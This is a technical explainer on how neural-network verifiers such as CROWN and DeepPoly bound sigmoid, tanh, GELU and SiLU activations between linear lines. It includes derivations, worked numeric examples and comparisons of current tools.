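# Linear relaxation bounds for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU activations

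## How a verifier encloses an activation between two lines

A neural network alternates affine steps, which multiply numbers by fixed weights and add fixed constants, with activations, which apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. Neural-network verification tries to prove that a trained network has some property on every input in a region. Testing alone cannot prove this because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can handle the affine steps easily, but the activations are harder. A common solution is linear relaxation, in which the verifier finds straight lines that provably lie below and above each activation's curve, then uses those lines in place of the curve.

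Two methods established this approach. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which accepts any activation if someone can supply such lines for it. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) derived a very similar method, DeepPoly, from the theory of program analysis. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) then extended the procedure from simple layered networks to arbitrary computation graphs. The accompanying software library, auto_LiRPA, offers it alongside plain interval propagation and several later refinements. The basic procedure is a two-line relaxation, meaning that it keeps exactly one lower and one upper line per activation.

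### The verification problem

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, state the problem as follows. The input x is a list of numbers, each of which may move between a lower and an upper limit, so the permitted inputs fill a box. The property is a linear inequality a·y ≤ d on the network's output y, where a·y is a weighted sum of the output's components. The property holds on the whole box exactly when

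v* = max (a·y − d), taken over all x in the box,

is zero or negative. Computing v* exactly is hard, because the activations make the maximisation highly non-convex. For ReLU networks, as Zhang and colleagues recall, the closely related task of finding the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer is NP-complete. A verifier that works by relaxation therefore settles for a number that is certain to be at least v*. If this number is zero or negative, the proof is done. If it is positive, nothing follows: the property may fail somewhere in the box, or the estimate may simply be too loose.

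Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes robustness as the most-studied property of this kind. A network is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. For a classifier with one score per class, this requires one linear inequality per wrong class, in which the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is below zero. The box then holds every image whose pixels each differ by at most some ε from those of a given image. Singh and colleagues point out that for a 784-pixel MNIST handwritten digit, even two permitted values per pixel give 2^784 images, too many to run the network on each one. Other requirements take a similar form, such as Albarghouthi's example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose output should be a right turn whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

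Some papers report a radius instead of a yes or no. Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds. They must recompute the lines at every trial value because the lines depend on how far each activation's input can move.

### The activation functions

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU are smooth curves. ReLU is the reference point because most of the verification literature developed around it.

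| Activation | Formula | Value at −1 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, σ(x) | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 0.2689 | 0.7311 |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) | −0.7616 | 0.7616 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | −0.1587 | 0.8413 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | x·σ(x) | −0.2689 | 0.7311 |

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most x. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, writes it with the error function as Φ(x) = ½(1 + erf(x/√2)). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU as a smoothed ReLU. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 depending on the sign, whereas GELU multiplies it by Φ(x), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. SiLU uses the sigmoid as the factor instead. Both are now used in popular models. Kern and colleagues list GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers as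 using GELU, and LLaMA as using Swish and its variants.

ReLU consists of two straight pieces. If its input can take only positive or only negative values, ReLU is linear over that range and the relaxation is exact. The four smooth functions have no straight pieces, so relaxing them loses some precision on every interval of positive width.

A verifier also has to know which formula the network really computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel give two cheaper approximations of GELU, one with tanh,

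0.5x·(1 + tanh[√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³)]),

and one with the sigmoid, x·σ(1.702x). At x = 1 the exact function gives 0.8413, the tanh version 0.8412 and the sigmoid version 0.8458. An upper line that touches exact GELU at x = 1 therefore passes underneath the sigmoid version, and a proof for one formula does not carry over to another without a fresh check.

### Back-substitution

The number z that enters an activation function is its pre-activation. Before a verifier can draw any lines it needs proven limits l ≤ z ≤ u, and the range [l, u] is the pre-activation interval. On this interval the two-line relaxation of an activation f consists of four numbers p, q, r and s with

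pz + q ≤ f(z) ≤ rz + s for every z in [l, u].

The slopes p and r may differ. Fast-Lin, an older method for ReLU networks, requires them to be equal, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of CROWN's improvement over Fast-Lin to dropping this requirement.

With such lines in hand for every activation, the verifier works from the output back to the input. This is back-substitution. To find an upper bound on a·y − d it proceeds like this:

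1. It writes a·y − d as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activation values plus a constant. The output layer is affine, so this loses nothing.
2. It replaces each activation value f(z) by a line. Where the coefficient is positive it takes the upper line, and where the coefficient is negative it takes the lower one.
3. It replaces each z by its affine formula in terms of the layer before, and collects terms. This step is exact too.
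4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the input coordinates remain.
5. It evaluates the resulting linear expression over the box, setting each coordinate to its upper limit if the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

The sign rule in step 2 is needed because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If pz + q ≤ f(z) ≤ rz + s, then 3f(z) ≤ 3(rz + s), but −3f(z) ≤ −3(pz + q). An upper bound on the output therefore uses the upper line for positive weights and the lower line for negative weights, and a lower bound does the reverse. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* expresses the rule by splitting each weight w into max(0, w) and min(w, 0). *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still gives the rule in the same form and uses DeepPoly as its running example.

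Step 5 has a closed form, which *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives for a box of radius ε around a point x₀. If back-substitution ends with the lower bound A·x + c, its smallest value over the box is A·x₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. Zhang and colleagues handle regions of other shapes, such as round balls, by replacing the sum of absolute values with another norm.

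For a ReLU whose interval contains both negative and positive numbers, the smallest convex region around the graph (the triangle relaxation) needs two lower lines, 0 and z, so keeping only one gives a looser region. Singh and colleagues still keep one line per side, because the number of bounds would otherwise grow exponentially. If an expression contains n activation values that each have two candidate lower lines, substitution produces 2^n different lower bounds, and the next layer multiplies them again. With one line per side, there is always exactly one expression to carry backwards. Kern and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, back-substitution returns the same bound as a general linear-programming solver given the same intervals and lines, but much faster.

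The pre-activation intervals come from the same procedure. In the first hidden layer each z is an affine function of the input, so step 5 alone gives its exact range. For a neuron in the second layer, the verifier treats z as the network's output and runs back-substitution twice, once for u and once for l, using the first layer's lines. It then draws the second layer's lines and repeats the process for the next layer. Because of this repetition, the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues put it at the order of m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Xu and colleagues therefore describe hybrids that obtain the intermediate intervals by a faster method, such as plain interval arithmetic, and use back-substitution only for the final output. The resulting intervals are still sound but wider, and lines that must hold over a wider interval generally lie further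 from the curve.

The example that Singh and colleagues work through shows how much there is to gain. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and two ReLUs receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each with the interval [−2, 2]. The lines on that interval are 0 below and 0.5z + 1 above. A neuron in the next layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Interval arithmetic sees two numbers between 0 and 2 and concludes that the sum is at most 4. Back-substitution gives

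0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

because x₂ cancels. The true maximum is 2, so even the better bound is well off. It was enough for the proof, however. The property in the example is that the first output always exceeds the second. Separate intervals for the two outputs leave their difference anywhere in [−1, 5.5], which proves nothing, while back-substitution on the difference itself gives [1, 4].

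### A worked example with GELU

Let x range over [−1, 1] and let y = GELU(x) − 0.5x.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. On [−1, 1], GELU ranges from about −0.170, its minimum, near x = −0.75, to 0.841. The other term, −0.5x, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the two ranges bounds y within about [−0.670, 1.341]. Reaching the upper end would require x to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

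Now take two lines as given for the moment, 0.5x below GELU and 0.5x + 0.3413 above it. GELU has the coefficient +1 in y, so the upper bound uses the upper line and the lower bound uses the lower line:

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.3413 − 0.5x = 0.3413

y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x = 0

The enclosure is [0, 0.3413], about a sixth as wide as before. This is the exact range, since y is 0 at x = 0 and 0.3413 at both ends. For 0.5x − GELU(x), the coefficient of GELU(x) is −1, so the lines swap roles and the enclosure is [−0.3413, 0].

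In this example, x reaches the output both through GELU and directly. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues handles such graphs by adding up all the coefficients that arrive at a node before going further back, and 0.5 and −0.5 cancel in this addition.

The bounds in this example are exact partly because the other term exactly cancels the slope of both lines. For y = GELU(x) alone, the same lines give [−0.5, 0.8413], while interval arithmetic gives a tighter lower bound of −0.170. Both enclosures are valid, so a verifier may use the tighter of the two lower bounds and the tighter of the two upper bounds.

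### When a line is valid

A line mx + b is a valid upper line for f on [l, u] if mx + b ≥ f(x) for every x in the interval. Subtracting mx from both sides turns this into b ≥ f(x) − mx for every x, and that holds exactly when b is at least as large as the largest value on the right. For a slope m, then,

smallest valid upper intercept = max of f(x) − mx over [l, u],

largest valid lower intercept = min of f(x) − mx over [l, u].

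Once the slope is fixed, the upper line can be lowered until it first touches the graph. Kern and colleagues build their whole method on this rule. Any slope, even a badly chosen or negative one, gives a valid line once the intercept is right. Zhang and colleagues consider only slopes of zero or more to simplify the exposition, but remark that their theorem extends easily to negative ones. The extension matters for GELU because the function decreases over part of its domain. Between −3 and −1, for instance, the line through the endpoints of its graph has a slope of about −0.077.

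If f is smooth, f(x) − mx reaches its maximum and minimum on a closed interval either at an endpoint or where its derivative, f′(x) − m, is zero. If the verifier can solve f′(x) = m, it only has to compare the values at these few points.

The two GELU lines above pass this test. GELU's derivative is Φ(x) + x·φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and on [−1, 1] it equals 0.5 only at x = 0. The candidates for m = 0.5 are therefore −1, 0 and 1, where f(x) − 0.5x equals 0.3413, 0 and 0.3413. So the upper intercept is 0.3413 and the lower one is 0. A slope of 0.3 is also valid, and the rule then gives the lines 0.3x + 0.5413 and 0.3x − 0.0253. Back-substitution through these lines bounds y = GELU(x) − 0.5x within [−0.225, 0.741]. This interval is correct but nearly three times as wide as the exact one.

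The lines are guaranteed to bound the activation only on the interval. At x = 2, the upper line 0.5x + 0.3413 equals 1.341, which is below GELU(2) = 1.954. A verifier can use the line only because it has already proven that x stays in [−1, 1].

### Gap and area

We can compare the tightness of relaxations by their gap or their area. The gap at a point x is the vertical distance between the upper and lower lines, and the area is the integral of the gap over [l, u]. Smaller is tighter for both. Shi and colleagues use the area to decide where to split an interval, and DeepPoly uses it to choose between its two lower lines for ReLU.

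The gap between the two lines is a linear function of x, so its average over the interval is its value at the midpoint. The area between the lines is therefore the width u − l multiplied by the gap at the midpoint. For GELU on [−1, 1], the lines with slope 0.5 have a gap of 0.3413 and an area of 0.683. The lines with slope 0.3 have a gap of 0.567 and an area of 1.133.

The area between the two lines is a local measure, calculated for one activation at a time without accounting for what the rest of the network does with that activation's output. Kern and colleagues note that most methods still minimise it, although the lines with the least area do not necessarily give the tightest bound on the network's output; a verifier has to tune the lines for the whole network to get that bound.

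### Convex and concave stretches

The intercept rule needs a slope to start from, and the shape of the curve suggests one. Call the straight line through the two endpoints of the graph on [l, u] the chord. A tangent line touches the graph at a point and has the function's slope there. A function is convex on an interval if it bends upwards, so that its slope never decreases, and concave if it bends downwards. Zhang and colleagues state the basic rule for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, but it holds for any differentiable function:

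- on a convex stretch the chord is a valid upper line and every tangent is a valid lower line;
- on a concave stretch the chord is a valid lower line and every tangent is a valid upper line.

The proofs are short. Any point between l and u has the form (1 − t)l + tu with t between 0 and 1, and convexity means that

f((1 − t)l + tu) ≤ (1 − t)f(l) + t·f(u).

The right-hand side is the height of the chord at that point, so the chord lies on or above the graph. The difference between the function and its tangent at a point d is f(x) − f(d) − f′(d)(x − d), which has derivative f′(x) − f′(d). Since f′ never decreases, this derivative is zero or negative to the left of d and zero or positive to the right. The difference therefore has its minimum at d, where it equals 0, so the tangent lies on or below the graph. If f is concave, −f is convex, and the same two arguments show that the chord of f lies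 on or below its graph and the tangent on or above it.

The chord is also the tightest upper line on a convex stretch, so the upper line involves no choice. Any valid upper line must be at or above the graph at l and u, where the chord meets the graph, and is therefore at or above the chord everywhere in between.

No single tangent is the tightest lower line across the whole interval. On [−1, 1], the tangent to GELU at x = 1, which is 1.083x − 0.242, is tight near the right end but very loose at the left end, where it equals −1.325 and GELU equals −0.159. The tangent at 0 is tighter on the left but looser on the right. The tangent at the midpoint leaves the least area between the line and the graph, because it touches the graph there and no valid lower line can be higher at that point.

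The two lines in the GELU example bound the function because GELU is convex on [−1, 1]. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives its second derivative as φ(x)(2 − x²), which is positive between −√2 and √2, or roughly −1.414 and 1.414. The upper line is therefore the chord through (−1, −0.1587) and (1, 0.8413), which is 0.5x + 0.3413, and the lower line is the tangent at the midpoint, which is 0.5x.

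Sigmoid is concave on [0, 2], so the chord, 0.1904x + 0.5, is the lower line, and the tangent at the midpoint, 0.1966x + 0.5344, is an upper line. The two lines are 0.041 apart at x = 1, and the area between them over the interval is 0.081.

On the wider interval [−2, 2], however, sigmoid is convex on the left half and concave on the right. The chord is above the function at x = −1 (0.310 versus 0.269) and below it at x = 1 (0.690 versus 0.731). Because it crosses the graph at x = 0, the chord is neither a valid upper bound nor a valid lower bound over the whole interval.

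## Sigmoid and tanh: one inflection point and three main cases

An inflection point is where a function changes between convex and concave. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, which means they increase everywhere and change from convex to concave at their only inflection point, zero. Singh and colleagues state DeepPoly's rule for functions whose first derivative is positive and whose second derivative is nonnegative exactly when x ≤ 0. Arctan has the same shape, so the rules below cover it too.

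Sigmoid and tanh are in fact the same curve on different scales, since

σ(x) = ½ + ½·tanh(x/2).

The same substitution therefore turns a line above tanh on [−1, 1] into a line above sigmoid on [−2, 2], so the worked numbers below apply to both functions. The derivatives take little compute once the function value is known, because tanh′ = 1 − tanh² and σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Each derivative is largest at zero, where it equals 1 for tanh and 0.25 for sigmoid, and falls towards zero on both sides.

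### CROWN's three cases

Zhang and colleagues sort a layer's neurons by the signs of l and u. They then use the following lines for an S-shaped function f.

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 (convex) | chord | tangent at any d in [l, u] |
| l ≥ 0 (concave) | tangent at any d in [l, u] | chord |
| l < 0 < u | line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 | line through the right endpoint that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 |

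The first two rows give the rule for convex and concave stretches but don't specify the tangent point. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022; a different group from CROWN's) describes how two verifiers choose it. VeriNet takes the tangent at the midpoint, and DeepCert takes the tangent parallel to the chord. On each of 20 networks, the average perturbation radii they could certify differed by less than 3%, with VeriNet ahead on 13 and DeepCert on 7.

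The tables of line parameters in the original CROWN paper agree with the table above and are a safer basis for an implementation than the paper's running text, which has two slips. The text calls the curve concave on intervals below zero, where it is convex, and it uses the upper line's name for both lines on intervals that cross zero.

### The upper line on an interval that crosses zero

Take l < 0 < u. An upper line has to be on or above the graph at l, and CROWN's passes exactly through that endpoint, (l, f(l)). The remaining choice is the slope m. The line is on or above the graph at a point x if f(l) + m(x − l) ≥ f(x), which is the same as

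m ≥ S(x), where S(x) = (f(x) − f(l)) / (x − l).

S(x) is the slope of the segment from the left endpoint to the point on the graph at x. The line is valid on the whole interval if m is at least the maximum of S, and the tightest line through the endpoint has m equal to that maximum.

To find the largest value, differentiate:

S′(x) = (f′(x) − S(x)) / (x − l).

S increases for as long as the curve at x is steeper than the segment that reaches it. Between l and 0 this is always so. There f′ increases, and S(x) is the average of f′ over [l, x], so it is smaller than f′ at the right end. To the right of zero the curve flattens, and S reaches its maximum at the point d where the two slopes agree:

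(f(d) − f(l)) / (d − l) = f′(d), with d ≥ 0.

This is the tangent equation in Zhang and colleagues' table. The left side is the slope of the line from the curve's left endpoint to its point at d, and the right side is the curve's slope at d. When the two are equal, the line touches the curve at d without crossing it there.

There is only one such point. Define

N(x) = f′(x)·(x − l) − (f(x) − f(l)),

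which has the same sign as S′(x). Its derivative is f″(x)·(x − l), and this is negative for every x > 0 because f is concave there. N is positive at zero and decreases from then on, so it can't cross zero twice. It does cross once. As x grows, f′(x)·(x − l) shrinks to nothing for sigmoid and tanh, while f(x) − f(l) stays positive.

The lower line is the mirror image. It passes through the right endpoint and touches the convex part of the curve:

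(f(u) − f(d)) / (u − d) = f′(d), with d ≤ 0.

A program can use the same routine for the lower line as for the upper line. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the lower line on [l, u] is the upper line on [−u, −l], rotated by half a turn around the origin. For sigmoid, the rotation is around (0, ½).

### Solving for the tangent point

For tanh the equation reads

tanh(d) − tanh(l) = (d − l)·(1 − tanh²(d)).

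The unknown d appears both inside tanh and on its own as a factor, so no rearrangement with elementary functions isolates it. Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search, using the sign of the function N, which is positive to the left of d and negative to the right. The sign at each midpoint determines which half of the current bracket to keep.

On [−1, 1] the search starts from the bracket [0, 1], where N(0) = 0.238 and N(1) = −0.683.

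| Midpoint x | N(x) | New bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.044 | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | 0.169 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 0.375 | 0.078 | [0.375, 0.5] |
| 0.4375 | 0.021 | [0.4375, 0.5] |

The bracket narrows to a width of about 0.001 after ten steps and 0.000001 after twenty, converging on d ≈ 0.458. A search that stops early returns a value slightly to one side of d, and which side keeps the bound valid depends on the formula that uses it. A line through the left endpoint with slope f′ at the computed value stays valid if that value is slightly too small, because the slope is then slightly too steep, whereas the tangent at the computed value stays valid if it is slightly too large.

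CROWN writes each line as α(y + β), where y is the pre-activation, so computing β requires dividing by the slope α. The slope is tiny far from zero (about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for sigmoid at 20), so Zhang and colleagues advise calculating the intercept αβ directly in such cases.

The search adds little to the total running time. Zhang and colleagues report that activations that are not piecewise linear take about 20% longer than ReLU. In their timings, tanh took 18 to 25% longer than ReLU on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 29 to 40% longer on a three-layer network for MNIST digits. These are times for whole proofs on separately trained networks, so they don't isolate the search.

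### When the chord is still valid

The derivation assumed that d lies inside the interval. If d ≥ u, S increases throughout [l, u], so its maximum is S(u), the slope of the chord. The chord is then a valid upper line, and the tightest one through the left endpoint. Zhang and colleagues give this rule and the corresponding rule for the lower line when d ≤ l in a footnote to their table.

Before searching, a program can compare f′(u) with the slope of the chord to tell which case applies. If f′(u) is at least this slope, then N(u) ≥ 0, d is not to the left of u, and the chord is the upper line. For the lower line, the test is whether f′(l) is at least the slope of the chord.

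For tanh on [−2, 0.5], the chord has slope 0.570, which is less than tanh′(0.5) = 0.786, so the chord is the upper line. At x = 0 the chord is at 0.177, while tanh is 0. Solving the tangent equation anyway gives d ≈ 0.770, which is outside the interval, and a line with slope 0.582. That line is also a valid upper bound on [−2, 0.5], but it reaches 0.490 at the right end, where the chord and tanh are both 0.462. Ignoring the footnote therefore gives a looser but still valid bound.

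The lower line on the same interval still needs the search. It passes through the right endpoint, touches the curve at about −0.244 and has slope 0.943. On an interval that crosses zero, the chord can replace at most one of the two lines, because a chord that was both an upper and a lower bound would have to coincide with the curve.

### DeepPoly's rule

DeepPoly avoids the equation altogether. Singh and colleagues define two slopes from the endpoints alone:

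λ = (f(u) − f(l)) / (u − l), the slope of the chord,

λ′ = min(f′(l), f′(u)), the smaller of the two endpoint derivatives.

The lower line always passes through the left endpoint and the upper line always passes through the right one, which is the opposite of CROWN's arrangement in the crossing case. The slopes are:

- lower line: f(l) + λ(x − l) if l > 0, and f(l) + λ′(x − l) otherwise;
- upper line: f(u) + λ(x − u) if u ≤ 0, and f(u) + λ′(x − u) otherwise.

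If l = u, both lines are the constant f(l) and the relaxation is exact.

The chord is valid where the rule uses it because the curve bends in only one direction there. The proof for the slope λ′ uses the fact that the derivative is smallest at an endpoint of [l, u]. The derivative of an S-shaped function increases up to zero and decreases after it, so for any point ξ in [l, u], f′(ξ) ≥ f′(l) if ξ ≤ 0, and f′(ξ) ≥ f′(u) if ξ > 0. Either way f′(ξ) ≥ λ′, so the curve is never flatter on the interval than a line of slope λ′.

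The rest is integration. For any x in the interval, the rise of f from l to x is the integral of f′ over [l, x], and this is at least λ′(x − l). Hence

f(x) ≥ f(l) + λ′(x − l).

In the same way the rise from x to u is at least λ′(u − x), which gives

f(x) ≤ f(u) − λ′(u − x) = f(u) + λ′(x − u).

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* reverses an inequality at the start of its proof, where it restates the condition on the second derivative, but the argument uses the correct version. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on the same rule, covers both the lower and upper bounds with one argument. A line of slope λ′ through any point of the curve lies below the curve to the right of that point and above it to the left. The whole interval is to the right of its left endpoint, so the line through that endpoint is a lower bound. Likewise,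 the line through the right endpoint is an upper bound.

On an interval where the function curves in only one direction, DeepPoly's choice is one of the lines that CROWN permits. When l > 0, the smaller endpoint derivative is f′(u), so the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the chord. For sigmoid on [0, 2], the tangent at 2 is 0.105x + 0.671. The area between this tangent and the chord is 0.171, about twice the 0.081 for the tangent at the midpoint.

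### Tanh on [−1, 1] with both rules

The endpoint values are tanh(±1) = ±0.7616, and the derivative at both ends is 1 − 0.7616² = 0.420. DeepPoly's lines are therefore

upper: 0.7616 + 0.420(x − 1) = 0.420x + 0.3416,

lower: −0.7616 + 0.420(x + 1) = 0.420x − 0.3416.

They are parallel, 0.683 apart, and the area between them is 2 × 0.683 = 1.37.

For CROWN the tangent point is d ≈ 0.458, where tanh equals 0.4287 and the slope is 1 − 0.4287² = 0.816. The upper line passes through (−1, −0.7616), so its intercept is −0.7616 + 0.8162 = 0.0546. By symmetry the lower line touches at −0.458:

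upper: 0.8162x + 0.0546,

lower: 0.8162x − 0.0546.

The gap is 0.109 and the area 0.22, about a sixth of DeepPoly's.

The same calculation on other intervals centred on zero shows how the difference depends on the width.

| Interval | CROWN slope | CROWN area | DeepPoly slope | DeepPoly area | CROWN's upper line at u | tanh(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.943 | 0.018 | 0.786 | 0.138 | 0.481 | 0.462 |
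| [−1, 1] | 0.816 | 0.22 | 0.420 | 1.37 | 0.871 | 0.762 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.582 | 1.59 | 0.071 | 6.58 | 1.362 | 0.964 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.353 | 6.60 | 0.001 | 15.9 | 1.824 | 0.999 |

As the interval shrinks around zero, DeepPoly's area tends to eight times CROWN's. Near zero, tanh(x) ≈ x − x³/3, and for this cubic the gap between the upper and lower lines on [−a, a] is 4a³/3 for DeepPoly and a³/6 for CROWN. The ratio is smaller on wide intervals, falling to 2.4 on [−4, 4]. DeepPoly's lines are almost flat there, so their area is only slightly smaller than the 16.0 given by constant bounds at tanh(−4) and tanh(4).

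CROWN's bounds are also tighter than DeepPoly's on asymmetric intervals. For tanh on [−2, 0.5], CROWN uses the chord as its upper bound, and the area between its two lines is 1.16. DeepPoly has to use the derivative at −2, which is only 0.071, as its slope, and the area between its lines is 3.12.

### What DeepPoly gains in return

One advantage of the rule is that it has a closed form. It uses only the function and its derivative at l and u, so it requires no search, stopping tolerance or table of tangent points. The derivatives can be computed directly from the function values.

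DeepPoly's two lines also give the activation's exact output range, as the last two columns of the table above show. The upper line has a positive slope and passes through (u, tanh(u)), so its largest value on the interval is tanh(u). The lower line has its smallest value, tanh(l), at l. CROWN's upper line on [−4, 4] rises to 1.824, although tanh never exceeds 1, and its lower line on [−2, 0.5] falls to −1.895 at the left end.

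Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to have this property. It stores numerical limits for every variable alongside its two lines, and requires that the lines never permit a value outside these limits. For ReLU this requirement can loosen the limits. With the lower line z on the interval [−2, 2], the analysis has to record −2 as the lower limit of the output, even though ReLU never returns a negative number. For sigmoid and tanh the requirement doesn't loosen the limits, because f(l) and f(u) are exact and the lines stay within them. A verifier that uses CROWN's lines can calculate f(l) and f(u) separately and keep them as limits on that neuron, but they don't help when the verifier substitutes the line into a longer expression.

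Either pair can give the better bound on the network's output, depending on how the network uses the activation afterwards. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1]. For y = tanh(x), DeepPoly's lines give the exact range, ±0.762, and CROWN's give ±0.871. For y = tanh(x) − 0.8x, the true range is ±0.062. CROWN's lines give ±0.071 because their slope of 0.816 almost cancels the 0.8, as in the GELU example. DeepPoly's shallower lines give ±0.722.

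An example by Zhang, Wu and colleagues in effect compares the two constructions on a small network. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and two sigmoids receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so each sigmoid's input ranges over [−2, 2]. The property holds if a certain output difference is always positive. The first pair of lines, found by minimising the area as VeriNet does, has slope 0.204 and intercepts 0.527 and 0.472. Halving and rescaling the tanh lines confirms that these are CROWN's lines, up to rounding. The other pair is the tangents at the two endpoints, which are exactly DeepPoly's lines on a symmetric interval.

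| Lines on [−2, 2] | Gap for each sigmoid | Range of the output difference | Property proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area (the same as CROWN's) | 0.055 | [−0.079, 6.073] | no |
| Endpoint tangents (the same as DeepPoly's) | 0.342 | [0.177, 5.817] | yes |

DeepPoly's lines succeed in this example where CROWN's fail, even though DeepPoly's are looser. Suppose one sigmoid has weight 1 in the output and the other has weight r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 1. Back-substitution then puts the output within 0.408 + 0.027(1 + r) of its central value with CROWN's lines, and within 0.210 + 0.171(1 + r) with DeepPoly's. The first number in each sum comes from the slope and the second from the gap. With r = 0 the distances are 0.435 for CROWN and 0.381 for DeepPoly, so DeepPoly's bound is tighter. With equal weights they are 0.463 and 0.552, so CROWN's is tighter. The two distances are equal at r ≈ 0.38. The ranges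 in the example are consistent with r of about 1/8, where DeepPoly's bound is tighter.

The example has two hidden neurons, so it does not show how often either rule does better on trained networks. The same paper compares three verifiers, VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, on 20 networks, but does not include CROWN or DeepPoly.

### How current tools handle the cases

Tool descriptions often use "CROWN" and "DeepPoly" interchangeably. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) call the two analyses equivalent. That is fair for back-substitution, but users can't tell from either name which lines a tool uses to bound sigmoid. Luna, their C++ program, uses CROWN's three cases, while *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* uses DeepPoly's endpoint slopes.

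Luna finds the tangent points by binary search over a precomputed table of sigmoid values. Its description differs from the original rule on intervals that cross zero. LeCates and Wu write that the chord cuts the curve on these intervals and can't be a sound bound, and they use a tangent line on both sides. This is true of [−2, 2], but the chord is a valid upper line for sigmoid on [−4, 1], which corresponds to the tanh example on [−2, 0.5]. A tool that follows Luna's description literally would use the tangent line with d beyond u there, which is sound but looser than the chord.

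Luna may lose some further precision by applying a test designed for ReLU to sigmoid layers. Before it draws any lines, the program runs plain interval arithmetic and marks a neuron as unstable if its interval contains both positive and negative values. It then uses back-substitution to tighten the intervals of unstable neurons only, on the assumption that the others already have an exact relaxation. That is true for ReLU, but a sigmoid with the interval [0, 2] still has a gap between its lines, which a narrower interval would reduce.

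LeCates and Wu compare Luna with auto_LiRPA, which they call the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes its lines by gradient descent. auto_LiRPA also supplies the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two leading verifiers in the last two rounds of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five of eleven benchmark sets from the 2025 competition, equal on four and slightly looser on two. But all the networks in those sets use ReLU, so the comparison doesn't test how either tool handles sigmoid. Luna supports sigmoid only with the fixed CROWN lines and can't tune them yet, although LeCates and Wu note that each sigmoid could have two free parameters, one per line. Tanh is not on Luna's list of supported operations, but a user could express it as 2σ(2x) − 1, which only adds affine steps around a sigmoid.

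CROWN's lines are also used outside image classification. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks networks that certify the safety of a controlled system, such as a robot arm or a vehicle. The network assigns a number to each state of the system, and the proof must show that the controller can always keep the system within the states where that number is zero or positive. Vertovec and colleagues bound this number with CROWN's procedure, but they had to extend the method to bound the network's gradient, which the proof also needs and which contains the derivative of each activation. The derivative of tanh rises to 1 at zero and then falls, so it isn't S-shaped. It has two inflection points, at about ±0.66, and the three cases in CROWN and DeepPoly don't apply to it.

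## GELU and SiLU: a dip below zero and two inflection points

GELU and SiLU have two inflection points, and unlike sigmoid and tanh, they don't increase everywhere. For negative inputs, they dip slightly below zero before they rise. CROWN's three cases and DeepPoly's endpoint slopes aren't valid for them without changes.

Both functions have the form

f(x) = x·g(x),

where the increasing factor g is Φ for GELU and σ for SiLU. Far to the right g is almost 1, so f(x) is almost x. Far to the left g shrinks much faster than x grows, so f(x) approaches zero from below.

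| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the minimum | −0.752 | −1.278 |
| Value at the minimum | −0.170 | −0.278 |
| Inflection points, ±c | ±√2 ≈ ±1.414 | ±2.399 |
| Slope at −c, the smallest anywhere | −0.129 | −0.100 |
| Slope at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope at c, the largest anywhere | 1.129 | 1.100 |

GELU's second derivative, given earlier, changes sign at ±√2. For SiLU, differentiating x·σ(x) twice gives

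f″(x) = σ′(x)·(2 − x·tanh(x/2)).

SiLU's second derivative is σ′(x)·(2 − x·tanh(x/2)). Since σ′(x) is always positive, the sign depends on whether x·tanh(x/2) is below or above 2. This product is 0 at x = 0, grows in both directions, and reaches 2 at x ≈ ±2.399. Both GELU and SiLU are therefore convex between their inflection points, −c and c, and concave outside that range.

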